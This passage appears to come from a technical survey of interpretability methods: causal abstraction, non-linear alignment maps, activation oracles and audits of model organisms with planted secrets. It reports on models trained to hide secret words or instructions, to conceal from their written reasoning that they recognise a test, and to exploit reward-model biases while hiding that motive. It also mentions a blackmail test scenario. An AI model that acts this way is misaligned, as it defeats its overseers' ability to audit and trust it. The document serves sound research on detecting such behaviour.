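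An erasure that has no effect can also be misleading, because later layers may still be able to recover the property. Suppose one number h in an activation is +2 or −2 when a property is present and +1 or −1 when it is absent. The average is 0 in both cases, so a fitted linear probe gives h no weight. But a later layer can compute max(0, h) + max(0, −h), which is 2 when the property is present and 1 when it is absent. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found this kind of recovery in a network from which LEACE had erased information about the background. At the layer of the erasure, a new linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59, but a non-linear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. This is less of a worry for Elazar and colleagues' main test, because only the word-prediction step came after the erasure.

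### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Erasure can show that a property matters, but not how the network uses it. Finding that out requires a hypothesis about the steps of the computation, written as an algorithm with named variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if each variable corresponds to a part of the network and setting the variable has the same effect on the answer as setting that part.

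Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a network small enough to check by hand. It takes four numbers, here 0 or 1, and decides whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being equal or unequal. The proposed algorithm first works out B₁, whether x₁ = x₂, and B₂, whether x₃ = x₄, and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree. The network's first layer computes

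h = ( max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃) )

Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the last two. The remaining layers compute

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

and the answer is "yes" if y is 0. The hypothesis is that the first two units encode B₁. To test it, run the network on a base input and a source input, copy those two units from the source into the base, and let the network finish.

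| | Input | First layer | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with the source's first two units | – | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

In the algorithm, the swap changes B₁ from "equal" to "unequal". B₂ is already "unequal", so the two now agree and the answer should be "yes", which is what the network outputs. Neither input gives this answer without the swap. If someone had assigned B₁ to the second unit alone, the swap would have replaced a 0 with a 0, the network would still have output "no", and the test would have failed.

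This procedure is called an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Trained networks rarely store a variable in a few dedicated units. Researchers therefore first apply an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to each variable. To perform a swap, they apply φ to the activations from both inputs, copy the variable's coordinates from one to the other, and apply φ⁻¹ to get an activation that the network can continue from. The alignment map is a conversion in the sense used so far, but it must also be invertible. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, φ is a rotation trained to make the swaps succeed as often as possible.

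With this restriction, the test can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two versions of a language model for the digit carried from one column to the next in addition. On new problems, swapping the best candidates produced the predicted answer only 1.6% and 12.5% of the time.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets the following assumptions:

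- The possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs φ using the fact that each activation identifies its input. The map can in effect look up the input, run the algorithm on it, and write each variable's value in a separate coordinate. The spare coordinates preserve the remaining information. After a swap, φ⁻¹ computes the algorithm's answer from the new values and outputs an activation that makes the rest of the network give that answer, so the network itself doesn't have to compute any of the variables.

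The hand-built network shows why the second assumption matters. A new algorithm could compare x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then check whether the two results agree. When every input is 0 or 1, it always gives the same answer as the original algorithm. But the network's first layer is (0, 0, 0, 0) for both the input 0, 0, 0, 0, where x₁ equals x₃, and the input 1, 1, 0, 0, where it doesn't. Copying coordinates from either source therefore has the same effect on the network, while the new algorithm predicts opposite answers. No map can align this layer with the new algorithm, because the layer doesn't preserve whether x₁ equals x₃.

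Language models don't discard information about their prompts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that a standard transformer gives different prompts different final activations with probability 1, both before and after training. They also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six models and found no pair with the same activation.

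### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They used a larger version of the equality task, with four vectors instead of four numbers, and compared rotations with non-linear alignment maps built from reversible neural networks. With rotations, accuracy for the two-step algorithm dropped sharply in the network's third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are no longer there in a simple form. With the non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. It also exceeded 80% on a network with random weights.

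Even the non-linear map got only about half of the swaps right for one algorithm, which copies the first vector and computes the answer from that copy and the other inputs. When the researchers cut the map's training set from 1,280,000 examples to 1,000, its accuracy on the training examples rose from at most 55% to more than 99%. A map of that size could memorise the answers to a thousand swaps but couldn't learn the complicated function that the proof describes.

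The language experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times. Sutter and colleagues aligned this algorithm with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million weights. With an eight-layer non-linear map, accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. It was also high for the two smallest models after training, although they never learned the task. In practice, then, alignment doesn't require the theorem's last assumption, that the model can do the task.

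The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The eight-layer map had aligned the model almost perfectly from the start of training, but maps of one or two layers did so only later. Rotations came close only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Training evidently brought the variable into a form that simple maps could find. This change is visible only with the simple maps, because the eight-layer map did equally well throughout.

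An unlimited map could therefore work out the answers itself and also make the network appear to use them. Strong probes can learn a task instead of reading the answer from an activation. People had hoped that interventions would avoid this problem, but they do so only if the map is limited. The same concern applies to edited text descriptions, where a language model maps the words back to activations.

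### Which maps to allow

The simplest response is to keep using linear maps. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is independent reason to think the variable is encoded linearly. Geiger and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly, and recent work such as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still searches only over rotations. But these searches would miss a variable encoded non-linearly. Linear maps may also have learned part of the task themselves in the Pythia experiment, where they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

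Non-linear methods can also improve accuracy in practice. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team added non-linear steps to the training of its alignment maps. For Llama-3.1, the accuracy of swapping a city's country rose from 58% to 70%. A related non-linear method brought no gain for the carried digit in addition. The organisers cited the random-network result and asked for more controls to show that the variables are in the model and not learned by the map.

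*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes choosing non-linear readers by the principle that shifting, stretching or rotating the activations shouldn't change what a class of readers can find. Readers that can multiply pairs of numbers meet this condition, and they could read a disc's colour in OthelloGPT. The class of all possible functions also meets the condition, so the principle still needs a limit on complexity.

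*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) avoids learning a map. The method keeps some of the network's units and replaces the others with constants or linear functions of the kept units. The map from the original network to the reduced one just takes the values of the kept units, so it cannot introduce a variable that the original network lacks. But people would still have to find out what the kept units encode.

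Another option is to report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, as researchers do for probes. In the Pythia experiment, researchers could distinguish a trained model from a random one with a one-layer map but not with an eight-layer map, so it is useful to take the same measurements on an untrained network as a baseline. Nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't justify this formally.

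Geiger and colleagues respond by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements every algorithm for its task. Philosophers once argued similarly that almost any physical object implements any computation under a loose enough definition. But Geiger and colleagues hold that an algorithm explains a system's behaviour well only if it also predicts what the system will do in new cases. For example, a child who uses the two-step algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A map that depends on a list of known inputs gives no reason to expect the algorithm to hold for new ones.

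Sutter and colleagues' results support such a test. The map's accuracy was low when they trained it on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with others. It passed in the main experiment, where the test sentences were new but the names weren't. The new cases must therefore differ from the training cases in whatever the map could have memorised, which isn't always as obvious as a list of names.

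A single accuracy figure can also hide which inputs an algorithm applies to. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) swaps a variable between every pair of inputs in a sample, in both directions, and looks for groups of inputs within which nearly all the swaps succeed. If 70% of all swaps succeed, these groups can show whether the failures are scattered or the network handles one kind of input differently. An auditor could then rely on the algorithm for inputs like those in the successful groups and look for another explanation of the rest.

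## Judging whether a conversion worked

A reader can be useful even if the model ignores what it finds, provided that its answers are right. Checking this takes more than a high score on a test set, because some readers score well without getting anything from the activations. A careful evaluation has six steps:

1. Fix the queries in advance, along with their wording, the layer and tokens to read, and the way of scoring answers.
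2. Find the correct answers by some means that doesn't involve the reader.
3. Put the same queries to cheaper methods, including ones that receive no activations.
4. Repeat the test on inputs unlike those used to build the reader.
5. Check whether the reader's confidence matches how often it is right.
6. Add up the cost in labels and computation.

Fixing the details in advance matters because small choices can change the result a lot. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B identified a hidden word 41% of the time from activations three-quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% of the time from activations halfway through. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%.

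Trying many settings and reporting only the best one overstates how good a reader is. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, for example, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried 18 ways of using an activation oracle to detect whether a model thought it was being tested. The best had a median AUROC of 0.632 over four datasets, compared with 0.362 for the same model without its oracle training. But when they also picked the best of the 18 ways for the untrained model, it reached 0.580.

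The queries also have to call for answers specific enough to be wrong. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a language model acting as judge classed 49.4% of an oracle's 77 answers as vague or generic. For example, the answer that the model is checking its work fits almost any maths problem, so it isn't evidence for or against the oracle's accuracy.

### Text inversion

If a reader answers by text inversion, meaning that it reconstructs the input text from the activations, an auditor who already has that text learns nothing from it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if people can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their study, first posted in September 2025, tested Patchscopes and a decoder trained on the LatentQA data.

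They began with six kinds of question from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the text and the question but no activations, and it averaged 64% accuracy. The trained decoder, which started from the same model and received activations, also averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With a second model, Ministral, text alone did better than either method.

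This showed that the questions could be answered without activations, but the decoder might still have been using them for more than recovering the input text. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations of one middle layer, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. Llama again averaged 64%, though it did worse than the decoder on questions about athletes. Recovering the input text could therefore account for nearly all of the decoder's score.

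A fairer test needs a target model that has information the decoder lacks. The researchers trained Llama on biographies of invented people, then asked the decoder for facts such as each person's home country. In one version the facts suited the names, in another they were shuffled among the people, and in a third both the people and the facts were pure fantasy.

| Facts the target model had learned | Home country right, text only | Home country right, decoder |
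|---|---|---|
| Suited to the names | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did well only when someone could guess the country from the name. When given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, it gave answers that matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. The decoder's scores of zero are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because the facts may not have been readable from those activations. On a related dataset with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe was right only 18–38% of the time.

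Li and colleagues also reversed the test. They trained the decoder on the fantasy facts and gave it activations from a model that had never been trained on them. A decoder that relied only on the activations should have failed, but this one was right 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of those answers would have been right by chance, but the decoder was clearly not getting the facts from the target model.

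These results suggest putting every question to three other sources:

- **A language model with the text and no activations.** If it does as well as the reader, the answer was in the text or was common knowledge.
- **The reader with no activations, or with activations from a different input.** If its answers stay just as good, they come from the question's wording or the reader's own knowledge.
- **The target model itself.** If it answers correctly when asked, nobody needs to read its activations.

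The most direct check for text inversion keeps the text the same and changes the model's internal state. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and one that lacked a necessary fact. They found 54 neutral snippets, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in the model's reasoning about both versions. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never correctly named the missing fact.

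In a test on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle revealed more without activations than with them. Its training had apparently loosened the restrictions it inherited from the original model, so what it revealed came from its own knowledge. The conference version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every oracle evaluation include a run without activations.

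Some methods for reading activations pass the same-text check. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave identical text to three versions of a model, each trained to hide a different word. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions of their activations gave three different answers. Text inversion can't explain this, because recovering the input text would have given the same answer for all three.

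Bauer and colleagues briefly tried a stricter control. They trained a model on the same questions as an oracle, but gave it all the preceding text instead of activations. It did about as well as the oracle, although they don't consider the result strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles could still help locate information or compare models, but they would be no better at monitoring than a trained text reader.

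### Models with planted secrets

An evaluation needs correct answers, so to test whether a method can reveal hidden knowledge, researchers usually plant the knowledge themselves. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known secret or trait. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced versions of Gemma 2 9B that give hints about a secret word, and Karvonen and colleagues later tested their oracles on these models. The secret word never appeared in the training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.

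They then compared several ways of finding the word, including the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to activations from an earlier layer.

| Method | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 2.4% |
| Logit lens | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 12.0% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 54.5% |
| Starting the model's reply with words like "My secret word is", after three rounds of the game | 57.5% |

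The two methods that used activations did much worse than the two best methods that didn't. Cywiński and colleagues gave little weight to the guessing model, since a model with a hidden aim wouldn't give hints about it. But the logit lens would have looked impressive in a study that compared it only with direct questions.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, added models that secretly knew the user's gender or secretly followed a coded instruction. Starting the model's reply for it, or having it write the user's next message, worked best in every setting. The researchers also checked that the models had learned their secrets. For instance, they asked the secret-word models to pick any word and give hints about it, and the hints were consistently about the secret word. Without such a check, a reader might find no secret because the model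 never learned one.

A secret word is the same in every conversation, but auditors often need to know something about one conversation. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply when it recognised a test, and to leave that recognition out of its written reasoning. This gave each reply a label, which they tried to predict from earlier activations using readers built on the original model. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 and the best oracle 0.632. The Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that estimates what the later layers would do, reached 0.717.

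The label is also imperfect, because the symbol appeared mostly when the prompt looked like an exam question and seldom when the original model would have remarked on the intent behind a request. Some of the readers' apparent errors may therefore be cases where the model recognised a test but didn't produce the symbol.

The study also shows why testing on one dataset is not enough. One probe had an AUROC of 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but scored below 0.5 on the other three datasets. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A probe could therefore do well on BBH just by detecting that word, and testing on BBH alone would not have shown that this one had learned nothing more general.

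### Whether planted secrets resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a secret by training a finished model on a small set of examples about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this can make the secret unrealistically easy to detect. It compared the activations of 33 model organisms with those of the models they came from, using only the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference usually pointed to the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated. An AI agent that received this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as an agent that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

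The likely reason is that every training example shared a subject, so the model learned to represent that subject weakly all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though sometimes the model learned the secret less well. The follow-up on secret-keeping models mixed in unrelated text for its secret-word and gender models, with more than ten unrelated examples for each one about the secret.

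How easily a technique finds a quirk can depend on how the quirk was trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 organisms, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines when the conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles and three other techniques still found the quirk much more easily in some organisms than in others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had blended them into the model's ordinary training, and usually harder still when a new model had learned them by imitating another organism's replies.

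These models had only about a billion weights, so the scores may not apply to larger ones. But no training method gave consistently easy or hard organisms across quirks and techniques, so it is risky to generalise from any one of them. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that there is "substantial doubt" about using current organisms to judge interpretability methods. Natural cases that someone later explains, such as the faulty training examples behind Claude's switches into Russian, are better evidence, but they are rare.

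### An audit from start to finish

Auditors rarely know which question to ask, so a realistic test should include finding one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. It had first learned from invented research documents that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

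An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To succeed, it had to discover that the odd habits had a common cause, which was that the model had learned about these biases and was exploiting them. According to Anthropic, when agents had no access to the training data, those with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of attempts and those without one in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. When agents could search the collection containing the invented documents, searching was enough and the NLA brought no benefit.

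Several choices may have favoured the NLA. It began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held traces of the invented documents, which makes it harder to tell what came from the activations. An auditor of a real model would build an NLA in the same way, however. The researchers also placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for these biases. NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown motive wouldn't know which layer to choose. Finally, the researchers extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

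A success rate of 15% is much better than 3%, but about 17 of every 20 reports still miss the cause. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would have to work out which three were correct. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and treats the results cautiously.

### AObench and misleading scores

AObench, Bauer and colleagues' set of tests for oracles, has 11 parts. Most are designed so that recovering the nearby text helps little. One part repeats the same-text check, with identical tokens taken from different contexts. In others, the oracle has to predict what answer the model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, or whether the model is about to change its approach. Two parts measure how often the oracle invents details and how specific its answers are.

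Work on the benchmark showed that accuracy alone can easily mislead. In a test for sycophancy, where a model tailors its answer to the user's opinion, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. Suppose an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and 0.25 for two sycophantic replies, and 0.10 and 0.05 for two honest ones. All four are below 0.5, so it answers "no" every time and its accuracy is 0.50. But it ranks both sycophantic replies above both honest ones, so its AUROC is 1. A threshold of 0.2 would separate the two groups, but finding that threshold takes labelled examples.

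Bauer and colleagues think this tendency to answer "no" largely explains the near-chance results that Jakkli and colleagues reported. It can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured an AUROC of only 0.60 for sycophancy. But that figure comes from just 20 prompts, so it is very uncertain.

Oracles can do much worse when they receive only the last activation, so AObench gives them activations from at least 20 tokens by default. Scores for open-ended answers remain noisy because another language model has to grade them, and Bauer and colleagues recommend that people also read the answers.

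### How far to trust one answer

To decide whether to trust an answer, an auditor can ask the oracle the same question several times, with some randomness, and keep the answer only if most of the replies agree. Bauer and colleagues tried this on secret-word models, requiring at least eight of ten replies to match. Without the filter, 46.6% of the oracle's answers were right. The filter kept 19.4% of the answers, and 94.3% of those were right.

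| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 183 | 11 | 194 |
| Discarded | 283 | 523 | 806 |
| All answers | 466 | 534 | 1,000 |

The auditor can trust nearly all the remaining answers, but loses 283 of the 466 right ones and has to generate ten times as much text. Checking for agreement also catches only errors that vary from one reply to the next, so a consistent error could pass the filter. For example, when Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the results of sums, it kept giving "10" and "12", even when the true answer was −8369.

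A more flexible approach attaches a confidence to each answer. The confidence is calibrated if, for instance, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To be useful, it must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, because an oracle that is right 41% of the time could be perfectly calibrated by attaching 41% to every answer.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, from May 2026, compared five ways of measuring the confidence of four oracles, again with secret words. Asking the oracle for a number was useless. In one example, its stated confidence was 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one, while agreement among 20 replies gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. One oracle's stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. Asking the oracle to choose among five labels from "very low" to "very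 high", and reading the probability it gave each, produced a partly informative measure.

The best method for separating right answers from wrong ones was to list the 20 possible words and compare the probabilities that the oracle gave them. It also raised accuracy on every oracle, more than doubling it on one. In free text, generic words such as "secret" had been taking probability away from the right word. But this method always picks a word from the list, so if the real secret isn't on it, the auditor will get a wrong answer, possibly with high confidence.

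When nobody could list the possible answers, agreement among 20 replies gave the best-calibrated confidence, and five secret words with known answers were enough to tune it. With more labelled examples, the probability the oracle assigned to its own answer, once corrected, worked about as well and needed only one reply. The extra replies hardly matter for a few important questions, but they could determine which method is practical for a monitor that runs all day. As with compiled networks, how much preparation is worthwhile depends on the number of queries.

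### Questions whose answers nobody knows

Tuning a confidence requires cases with known answers, and some of the most important questions have none. For instance, nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time when asked after a conversation, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Neither measure shows what the models believed during the conversation, since asking a model about testing may lead it to consider the possibility for the first time.

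Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by changing things that should affect the belief. When they added a direction associated with being tested to the activations of Opus 4.6, NLA descriptions mentioned tests more often, and when they subtracted it, less often. This happened on all six evaluations they tried, so the NLA does seem to track something related to the belief. But they caution that a rate of 20% in the descriptions doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's written reasoning did.

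Checks of this kind require people to know which way the answer should move. In the vault, people could make the footage look more suspicious and see whether the reader becomes more likely to report a theft. A direct translator might pass, but so would a human simulator, because people who saw the footage would become more suspicious. Staged thefts could distinguish the two readers, but people can't stage a theft that relies on physics they don't understand. If a predictor's plan relied on such physics, no current test could show whether the reader's answer about the diamond was true.
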